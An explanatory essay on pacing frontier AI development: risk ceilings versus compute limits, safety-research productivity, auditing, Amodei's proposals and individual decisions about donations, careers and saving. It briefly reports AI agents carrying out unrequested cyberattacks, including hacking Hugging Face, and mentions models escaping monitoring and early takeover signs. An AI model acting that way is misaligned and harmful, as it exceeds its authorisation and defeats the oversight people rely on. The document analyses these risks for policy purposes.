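A strict ceiling might slow American companies so much that China overtakes them. Gan therefore studies a government that promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to ensure that no stage of AI progress arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped.

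In Gan's model a company divides its computing power, or compute, among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. At full speed customers get 45 percent, safety 5 percent and capability 50 percent. Total compute doubles every six months. Capability F rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end, and the hazard per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · F′] · exp(−S)

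The first term, h(F), is the state risk of running a model of capability F for a month. The second is the transition risk of advancing to a stronger model at speed F′. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales both risks down. Each increase of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in S halves both risks for the current model and all later ones.

By itself, slower development adds state risk, which accumulates over time, and leaves the total transition risk unchanged. Delay therefore helps only if safety research or compute growth during the delay reduces risk.

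When the company uses the usual 5 percent of its compute for safety research, safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, enough to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no compute of its own and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If the company moves all its compute to safety research, the share rises twentyfold, but learning is only 2.74 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 · √20).

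At full speed, the hazard rate rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.20 a month at the end, which would give a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 0.016 each, which is somewhat looser than the AI Futures Project's example.

### When no policy can keep both promises

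Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. The company has to bring it down by that factor before takeoff ends:

- Knowledge needed: ln(57) = 4.05, or 5.8 halvings
- Fastest possible learning: 0.086 × 2.74 = 0.236 a month, or one halving every 2.9 months
- Shortest time to comply: 4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months
- Time available: 18 months of normal development plus 12 months of delay, or 30 months

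If safety research is as productive as assumed, it takes 17.2 months, which is within the 30-month limit. If it is half as productive, the same learning takes 34 months, and the company must break one of its promises. The company can keep its promises only if research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as assumed. Below that, pausing or reordering the research cannot help, because the company still needs the same knowledge and cannot produce it any faster.

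This test is generous because the company can put all its compute into safety for the whole 30 months, which would leave none for building the final model. It also uses Gan's looser ceiling. With a ceiling of exactly 1 percent per company, the final hazard is 94 times the limit, learning takes at least 19.3 months, and the dividing line rises to 0.64.

A risk ceiling is no guide to whether a government should give up the ceiling or the deadline when it can't keep both. If the government keeps the ceiling and gives up the deadline, Gan's simulated company finishes 25 months late at half the assumed productivity and 52 months late at a quarter of it. The ceiling requires that delay regardless of what is lost by waiting, much as lexical priority would. If the model already in use is too dangerous to run, even stopping all research doesn't bring the hazard under the ceiling, and the company has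 to withdraw the model.

### Learning first

Gan also describes a policy that lets the company keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance capability. It then follows the full-speed capability path one year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so the capability research that would have taken 50 percent of its compute a year earlier takes 12.5 percent, and the rest goes to safety research.

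This needs a productivity above the minimum of 0.57, mainly because each advance adds risk while the company is still advancing. In Gan's scenario, this doubles the hazard of the last step, so one more halving is needed. At a productivity of 0.69, the year of learning provides 1.96 of the 4.74 units of knowledge required, and the 18 months of development provide the other 2.78. The total risk of catastrophe is then 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the risk is 2 percent.

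Customers get no services for 30 months. Over five years, they lose only 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received, because compute keeps growing and most of that value comes later. But a company with no sales for that long would need someone else to pay for its chips.

Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the services customers lose under the policy. If the government could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, the company could learn for only 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its compute. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services, and the risk would be 8 percent. But if half of what researchers learn from early models stops being useful by the end of takeoff, learning first requires a productivity above the assumed value.

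The low risk comes from this policy and not from the ceiling itself. A company could obey both rules and still keep the hazard just under the ceiling for all 30 months. The total risk would then be

1 − exp(−0.0492 × 30) = 77 percent

which is slightly more than the 75 percent risk of full-speed development with no ceiling. Gan notes that a limit on the cumulative hazard would control the total directly. That would be a better rule, though it would be just as hard to meet by a deadline.

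### Who gives up the compute

More compute for safety means less for customers or capability research. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares these two sources of compute by how much drawing on each reduces the hazard per unit of service that customers lose.

Taking compute from capability research delays the end of takeoff by about 0.11 months for each percentage point, while taking it from customers doesn't change the dates of AI progress. The delay gives safety researchers more time, so a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers. But customers also wait longer for better models, and for the compute that the company frees from capability research when takeoff ends.

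The better source of compute for safety research therefore depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use. If they could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after takeoff, they would lose a lot from a delay, so they should supply the compute for safety research. If they could use less, capability research should contribute too. In Gan's main case, customers end up with 95 percent, so they should supply it. If they could use none of the freed compute, they would stay at 45 percent, and capability research should contribute.

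It also reverses if companies already spend most of their compute on research. Gan puts the threshold at a research share of 64 percent, and cites 2026 accounts in which one leading company spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking compute from capability research costs customers less for the same cut in hazard, however much of the freed compute they could later use.

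Safety research funded by customers cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent for a fairly small sacrifice, equal to about two months of the services customers receive during takeoff. The company does more of this research early, because early knowledge protects every later model. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the same sacrifice lowers it to 14 percent. Both reductions are well worth it, but a 51 percent risk of permanently losing control is still terrible.

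### Where the numbers come from

None of these results is a forecast. The figures of 18 months, 75 percent, 40 percent and a year's lead over China come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an illustration and described itself as highly uncertain. Gan assumed most of the rest, including how compute is divided and how quickly extra safety research stops helping.

The productivity of safety research is the least reliable input. Gan derives it by treating the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, but the AI Futures Project offered that figure as a guess about the effect of a system of risk assessments. The threshold of 0.57 is a fraction of the productivity Gan derived, so it depends on the same guess.

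Other inputs change the threshold considerably. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent and the ceiling stays at 0.0492 a month, the final hazard is only about 12 times the ceiling. Learning then takes at least 10.5 months, and the government can keep both promises only if productivity is above 0.35. (Gan's own check for lower risks finds no change in the threshold, because it tightens the ceiling in proportion.)

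The structure of the argument is more reliable than its figures. A government that promises to bring the hazard below a set level by a certain date needs reason to believe that safety research will work fast enough, and it can currently base that belief only on opinion.

### Estimating a 1 percent risk

A ceiling also requires someone to estimate the hazard every month. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a critique on the AI Futures Project's own blog, argues that nobody knows how to do this well enough. Westover considers rules under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He thinks nobody knows, even in theory, what a convincing argument would look like for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement.

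A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that a company is complying with a risk ceiling. A company with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each month has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without one, and a company with a 5 percent monthly risk still has a 54 percent chance.

Averaging several estimates does not solve the problem. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent. The average is 1.9 percent, so the company exceeds the limit. If the government replaces the most worried assessor with one whose estimate is 1 percent, the average falls to 0.5 percent and the company passes. Published estimates of AI risk vary more than these three, so the choice of assessors could easily decide the result.

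Assessors might also disagree about what they are estimating. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps. An early sign might be that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, and a late sign might be that more than a billion people are dead. Early signs are harder to agree on, but governments may have lost the power to act by the time the late ones appear.

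Experts share these doubts. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, surveyed 166 people from government, business, universities and civil society in 2024. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with these average scores:

| Statement about risk thresholds | Average |
|---|---|
| Companies should examine a system further if it exceeds one | 1.49 |
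| Companies may play down risks to stay below them | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes them hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| They should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |

The average response was exactly zero on whether a company that exceeds a threshold should automatically lose permission to deploy. These experts wanted risk estimates to prompt closer scrutiny, but were much less sure about using them as a hard limit. The survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made thresholds look more popular than they are.

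In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) accepts that decisions to block a model will rest on contested judgements. He still wants the government to have that power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. This is a good argument for outside control but a weaker one for a numerical ceiling, since a regulator doesn't need to decide whether the risk is 0.9 or 1.1 percent before blocking a model that tries to escape monitoring.

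### Low estimates and missing tests

Companies will press for low estimates. Billions of dollars could depend on whether an assessor puts the risk at 0.9 or 1.1 percent, and no later event is likely to show that the lower figure was wrong. Westover expects "safetywashing", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. He adds that vague standards allow favouritism, because regulators could be stricter with a company they dislike and nobody could prove it.

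The AI Futures Project made the same point when it proposed the ceiling, and offered partial remedies. Every company would face the same assessors with the same weights, and the assessors would have full access instead of seeing only what the company chose to show them. Neither remedy helps if all the assessors give in to the same pressure.

A ceiling can also reward a company for not finding out how risky its models are, which is another case of Blau's dilemma. Westover warns that companies would have less reason to run tests in which a model might misbehave, such as trials of its hacking skills, or to release models to the public, where others might discover problems. Everyone would then know less about what the most advanced systems can do. Assessors could counter this by choosing the tests themselves and assuming a bad result for any test a company has not run.

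Westover's other main objection is that a rule that stops only dangerous deployments may take effect too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down earlier, in case the brakes are weaker than expected. A company that stops just short of a dangerous model may also have already developed the methods for building it, and a less careful group could steal them.

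This objection applies less to the AI Futures Project's ceiling, which covers everything a company does, not only what it deploys, so assessors could in principle include the risk of theft. But the group concedes that such indirect effects would be hard to capture in monthly assessments, which might also do little to encourage safety research whose benefits come years later.

### Amodei's proposals

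Anthropic's chief executive has proposed restrictions without a numerical ceiling. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for safety research. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

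*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or release if a model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". This is a chance constraint with no value specified for δ. It avoids false precision, but officials must decide what is acceptable case by case, while a company waits for the answer.

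Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay an AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If all of that delay came at the start of takeoff, and safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to between 60 and 64 percent. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period lasts 14 days, and Lifland estimates that it would cause a delay of about four weeks if the company kept it up throughout takeoff.

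The deeper disagreement is about how low the risk can go. Amodei believes that the right choices can make it very small, and he opposes a pause because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will be enough. Gan's figures are consistent with either view, since they give a low risk if safety research is productive and a high one if it isn't.

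### Ceilings or fixed shares of compute

Instead of limiting risk, a government could limit how companies use their compute. In the AI Futures Project's example, companies reserve at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Westover prefers such limits for now, or a rule against using models from the last six months in AI research.

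Under fixed shares, the government knows roughly when each stage of AI will arrive but not how dangerous it will be. Under a ceiling it is the other way round, at least if the assessors are right. Gan compares such rules across ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works:

| Rule | Change in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 15 to 71 points lower |
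| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 21 to 68 points lower |
| Only older models in AI research | from 12 points higher to 36 lower |
| Ceiling | from 24 points higher to 74 lower |

In Gan's simulations, the ceiling produces both the best result and the worst. It can increase the total risk because it does nothing until the hazard reaches the limit, and then slows the company late in takeoff, when each month of running its models is most dangerous. This gives some support to Westover's point about braking early. Minimum shares for safety research can also increase the risk, but only if the research is nearly useless. If it achieves nothing, they raise the risk by about 5 points.

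The AI Futures Project has the opposite worry, that fixed shares add most of their extra time early in takeoff rather than late, when AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves. Gan agrees that late delay helps if stronger models make safety research more productive. Nobody yet knows whether that gain will be large enough to outweigh the added danger.

A risk ceiling also gives companies better incentives than a limit on compute, if the risk estimates are good. A company that finds a safer but less efficient design can use it to meet a ceiling, but gets no credit under a compute limit. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), this is why Amodei now prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards.

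Compute is much easier to check than risk. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a way to check it. A company would log every job on its chips, including the user, the model and the data. It would classify each job by whether it helps make models more capable, publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor verify them. Any job that served both capability and safety research would count as capability research, to stop companies from passing off capability research as safety research. Dean and Larsen think a determined company could cheat the basic version, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

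An error of 6 percent is tiny when two competent assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of risk. For the next few years, limits on compute therefore look like the better rule, and risk assessments can be used to justify tightening them or withdrawing a particular model. A risk ceiling would become more attractive if researchers learned to measure how much their work reduces the hazard.

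### Rules for every company

Either kind of rule needs to cover all the leading companies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that compete for a commercial prize. Each one gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. If they race, they finish takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the three together, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4 percent. If only one company slows to that pace, the others slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less.

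In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects the companies to race as fast as before, because each still gains as much from getting ahead. A binding American law could slow them down, but a 69-month takeoff would take more than four years longer than one at full speed, and the United States leads by only about one year.

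## What individuals should give up for AI risk

Private individuals cannot set the pace of AI development, but they decide how to use their own money and careers. Someone who puts survival first also has to decide whose survival she means. If she means humanity's, lexical priority requires her to give up nearly everything she owns to make a catastrophe very slightly less likely. If she means her own, her best choice may be to help speed up AI development, even at a high risk that AI kills everyone.

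### A donor with $1,000

Suppose a $1,000 donation to AI safety lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a trillion. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 0.008 lives on average. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay about tiny probabilities, assumes that malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000. At that rate, $1,000 spent on bednets saves 0.25 lives, about 31 times as many.

Under lexical priority, the donor gives to AI safety anyway, and keeps giving until she has only what she needs to stay alive and go on earning. If she earns $60,000 a year and can live on $15,000, she gives away $1.8 million over 40 years. This lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 560 million and saves 14 lives on average, while the same money spent on bednets would have saved about 450.

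The comparison depends on how much safety the money buys:

| Cut in extinction risk per $1,000 | Present lives saved on average | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 | $125 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | $1,250 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | $12,500 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | $125,000 |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0008 | $1.25 million |

Only the middle row has a source, and the others are assumptions. The essay cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill for the view that, on conservative estimates, $1 billion spent on AI safety would cut the risk by about one in 100,000. If every dollar cut the risk equally, $1,000 would cut it by about one in 100 billion.

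A $1,000 donation to AI safety does as much good as one to bednets if it lowers the chance of AI catastrophe by about one in 32 billion. If it lowers the chance by more than that, the donor can justify it by counting only people alive today. The sourced estimate is about a third of that threshold, and counting two more generations of the same size would close the gap. Since nobody knows the true effect to within a factor of three, a thoughtful donor could choose either cause. If the reduction is only one in 10 trillion, bednets are clearly better unless very large numbers of future people count, in which case expected value reasoning can become fanatical too. Under lexical priority, the donor gives the same amount in all of these cases.

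A government can reasonably fund some work on AI risk that a donor should pass over. If $1,000 lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion, saving a life costs $125,000. That is worthwhile for an American agency that values a life at $10 million, but a donor could save more lives by buying bednets with the same money.

### Giving a fixed share

Many donors cap their moral obligations by giving a fixed share of their income. The best-known example is the pledge run by Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10 percent. The donor above would give $6,000 a year and keep the rest with a clear conscience.

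A fixed share does not depend on how much good the money does. If a donor's share is $6,000 and each $1,000 cuts the risk by one in a billion, her gift would save 48 lives on average, and she would stop there even though another $1,000 would save eight more. If each $1,000 cut the risk by one in 10 trillion, she would still give $6,000, to save about 0.005 lives. The safe minimum standard for species has the same fault when a government fixes a cost ceiling in advance.

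The share also doesn't specify where the money goes, so a donor who puts humanity's survival first could spend all of it on the least effective AI project in the table. The share is also the same at every income. On the logarithmic scale from the first section, giving 10 percent is an equal sacrifice for someone who earns $20,000 and someone who earns $2 million. But the richer person's gift does a hundred times as much good, which is a reason for her to give a larger share.

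Giving a modest share of income is still a good rule for most people, because they can keep to it. Someone who gives $6,000 a year for 40 years gives $240,000, which is more than the $225,000 from someone who gives $45,000 a year but quits, exhausted, after five years. Donors can use the rule to decide how much to give, as long as they compare causes by how much good each does.

### Wanting to be alive in 2150

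Now take a 30-year-old who puts her own survival first and wants to be alive in 2150. Without new medicine she has almost no chance. Suppose rapid AI development carries a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, and if it doesn't, there is a 10 percent chance that it extends her life for long enough. Her chance of seeing 2150 rises to

0.5 × 0.1 = 5 percent

so her rule favours rapid development, while humanity's chance of survival drops by half. It would favour much worse gambles too. If her chance without AI is one in a million, a path with a 99.998 percent risk of extinction doubles it. She is in the same position as Roy's investor, who gambles when every safe portfolio falls short of her target.

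The advice reverses if she only wants to survive to an earlier date. Her chance of being alive in 2050 is above 90 percent without AI and below 50 percent with it.

Even a selfish person may do better to wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can. *Motivations and incentives around AGI* (Mironov, 2026) compares two hypothetical cases. Without a pause, AGI arrives in three years and has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. With a pause, it arrives in 15 years and has a 5 percent chance of doing so. In both cases, if people survive, there is a 20 percent chance that AGI cures all illness, including ageing. A selfish person's chance of a cure is therefore 16 percent without the pause, and 19 percent multiplied by her chance of living through the 12 extra years with it. The pause is better for her if her chance of living that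 long is above 84 percent, which is true of nearly every 30-year-old, but most 75-year-olds are well below that threshold.

### Bostrom's case for launching soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), whose earlier Maxipok principle puts existential risk first, works out what would be best for people already alive. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He compares it instead to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades.

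His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, people could expect to live another 1,400 years. A launch with probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

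Waiting could make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m1 the rate after a successful one (1/1,400) and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Life expectancy is highest if people launch once the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Until then, a little more waiting removes enough AI risk to make up for the ordinary deaths it allows. The formula gives these waits, in years:

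| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Long waits make sense only if the risk starts high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait gives people most of the safety they can get. If it hardly falls at all, waiting usually adds too little safety to justify the delay.

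If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, after which people launch at a risk of 19 percent. Discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the wait to 11.3 years, because distant centuries count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years.

Maximising humanity's chance of survival leads to a very different launch date. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction, and safe AI would remove them. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, people should wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI is below 1 percent. At Bostrom's death rate, about 60 percent of people alive today would die before the launch.

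Bostrom also models safety research that speeds up once researchers have a complete system to study and slows down after they solve the easiest problems. The best plan is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it widely. Effective anti-ageing medicine developed without AGI would justify a much longer wait, because fewer people would die during it.

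In Bostrom's model, people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence, so giving their interests extra weight brings the best date forward. Bostrom also considers the view that life beyond about 70 adds little value, which would call for much longer delays. He rejects it because people's reluctance to live much longer may reflect the illness and loneliness of old age today, which superintelligence might cure.

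### Objections to the surgery comparison

A patient who agrees to risky surgery risks mainly her own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who would refuse. Bostrom's model cannot account for this difference because it averages over the whole population. He notes that the risk in the model could equally be the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would slightly raise life expectancy, though hardly anyone would call that an improvement.

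In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is older than most of the people it is meant to benefit, and he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Many people also want the world to continue after they die. A reply under the paper's forum version accepts this, and counts the interests of existing people as only one consideration in a "moral parliament", where each ethical view gets some influence. In an opening note, Bostrom advises against fixating on his numbers and says that the argument based on future generations still needs separate analysis. He draws no firm policy conclusion, and lists ways a pause could backfire, such as secret military projects or a temporary ban that becomes permanent.

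The paper is therefore useful for showing why it matters whose survival a rule protects. Delay harms people alive today, but a leader who cared only about living to a distant date might rationally accept a risk that is terrible for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) makes the second point directly, and adds that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors will accept riskier gambles than humanity should. Mironov thinks power worsens this conflict between a leader's interests and humanity's. If AGI obeys the ruler or chief executive who launches it, that person might gain control of the world, while everyone else faces the same risk of death for a much smaller benefit.

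### What people pay to stay alive

Almost nobody gives their own survival lexical priority in everyday life. American agencies value a statistical life at $10 million, which implies that workers will take a job with an extra one in 10,000 risk of death a year for about $1,000 more pay. Workers who put survival first would turn down the riskier job at any wage.

Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of death at about one in a million for every 500 miles by car or 35 miles by bicycle. If a life is valued at $10 million, a driver should want about $10 to accept the risk of driving 500 miles, or 20 cents for a ten-mile trip. People make such trips to see a film or buy cheaper groceries, and a lexical rule would forbid nearly all of them.

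Estimates of the value of life are rough, since workers may misjudge the dangers of a job or have little choice about taking it. But even a value ten times as high would be finite. The behaviour closest to lexical may be that of hospital patients aged 80 and over in a study Bostrom cites. When asked how much of their next year of life they would trade for excellent health, over two thirds offered a month or less, though many of the others would have traded more.

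People become more cautious as the risk gets larger. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, even though the toss would leave their life expectancy unchanged. Someone can therefore accept the small risk of driving to the cinema for fun and still sensibly refuse a 50 percent risk of death from AI.

Greaves and MacAskill use seat belts to argue that it isn't fanatical to act on a one-in-a-million chance. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, so the example doesn't support making large sacrifices. The case for donating is weaker still if the donor considers only herself. Cutting her own risk of death by one in a trillion is worth about a thousandth of a cent to her, so any good reason to give $1,000 must come from its benefits to other people.

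### Changing careers

Giving up time is often a larger sacrifice than giving up money, and some forecasters think little time remains before superintelligence. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median arrival date of early 2028 if nobody slows development. His main evidence is a report by the evaluation group METR on how far AI has automated research at Anthropic. He concludes that, in many of the futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment, only a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months would prevent catastrophe.

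Jurkovic therefore advises most non-technical people in AI safety to drop projects that won't help until later, and to either press AI companies to slow down voluntarily or lobby California's government. He thinks lobbying in Washington would become promising after an incident about ten times as serious as the one in July, when a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He wants technical people outside the companies to develop ways to measure AI progress and to look for evidence of danger.

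His record is a reason for some caution, because someone who changed careers with each forecast would have finished very little. In December 2024, in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he expected AGI within three years. In February 2026 he moved his median to the end of 2029 because his predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too bold. Nine months later he expected superintelligence in early 2028.

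But forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone's were too low, except those of company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes several prominent people who shortened their timelines in November, though many sceptics remain. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for planning across a wide range of timelines. His 80 percent range is 3 to 100 years, according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*.

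A person can use such forecasts without betting everything on one date. Suppose she can start lobbying now or train for two years first. Lobbying does 3 units of good if the crucial decisions come within a year and 1 unit if they come later. Training does nothing in the first case and 4 units in the second. If q is the probability that the decisions come within a year, lobbying is better when

3q + (1 − q) > 4(1 − q)

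or when q is above 50 percent. The units are invented, but the example shows why a short median date does not settle the matter. Someone who puts the chance at 30 percent should train, even though she takes the danger seriously.

Jurkovic's advice makes most sense for the people he addresses, who already work on AI safety and can change projects easily. A nurse would have to give up much more. If she takes a $30,000 pay cut to campaign about AI, she gives up as much as someone who donates $30,000, and that donation could save 7.5 lives through bednets. To match that, her work would have to cut extinction risk by about one in a billion a year, before counting the patients she no longer treats. Under lexical priority, she would have to make the move for any reduction in risk, however small.

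In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) acknowledges that most people cannot switch to working on AI risk full time. He argues that the public can still have an enormous effect by making AI safety a political priority, because large majorities already want more careful development but few treat it as urgent. Writing to a politician takes an hour, so it needs to achieve far less than a change of career to be worthwhile.

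In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposes that anyone who reorganises their life around AI risk should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 still feels much as it did in mid-2025. Todd's results suggest that AI is moving too fast for that condition to hold, but setting a review date is sensible whenever a forecast justifies a large sacrifice.

### Saving for retirement

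Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has not paid into his American workplace pension for about ten years. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) raises the question of whether to pay into a pension when the risk is much lower.

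A simple model gives both of them an answer. Let s be the share of income a person saves, π her chance of surviving to retire and w the importance of retirement compared with her working life. On a logarithmic scale she maximises

ln(1 − s) + wπ · ln(s)

which gives s = wπ/(1 + wπ). If she would save 15 percent when sure of surviving, w is about 0.18, and the best shares are:

| Chance of surviving to retire | Share of income to save |
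|---|---|
| 100% | 15% |
| 90% | 13.7% |
| 50% | 8.1% |
| 20% | 3.4% |

A 10 percent risk barely changes the plan. A 50 percent risk roughly halves her saving but doesn't end it, because she would be very poor if she survived without savings. Annapurna (2026) asked on the forum LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* One reply argued that even someone with an 80 percent chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20 percent.

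Survival-first rules lead to worse advice. Under a rule that puts humanity's survival first, a woman should empty her pension and donate it. If she instead caps her chance of being poor in old age at 5 percent, she can stop saving once she thinks extinction is 95 percent likely, because she then has at most a 5 percent chance of living to be poor.

The model leaves out how AI might change the value of savings. The table shows saving falling as the risk rises, so *Career decisions if you take AGI seriously* goes too far in omitting extinction on the grounds that it doesn't change what a person should do tomorrow. But the futures in which people survive can matter just as much. Mironov points out that savings would hardly matter in a utopia, but could matter a great deal if AI made human labour worthless and left people dependent on what they already owned. He adds that savings might then be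 too small to help, or property rights might not last.

Suppose someone expects a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, a 20 percent chance of abundance that makes savings pointless, and a 30 percent chance that wages collapse and savings matter three times as much as usual. Only the wage collapse gives her a reason to save, so 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 replaces π, the probability of survival. She should therefore save 13.7 percent of her income, the same as someone who expects a 10 percent risk of extinction and an otherwise ordinary retirement.
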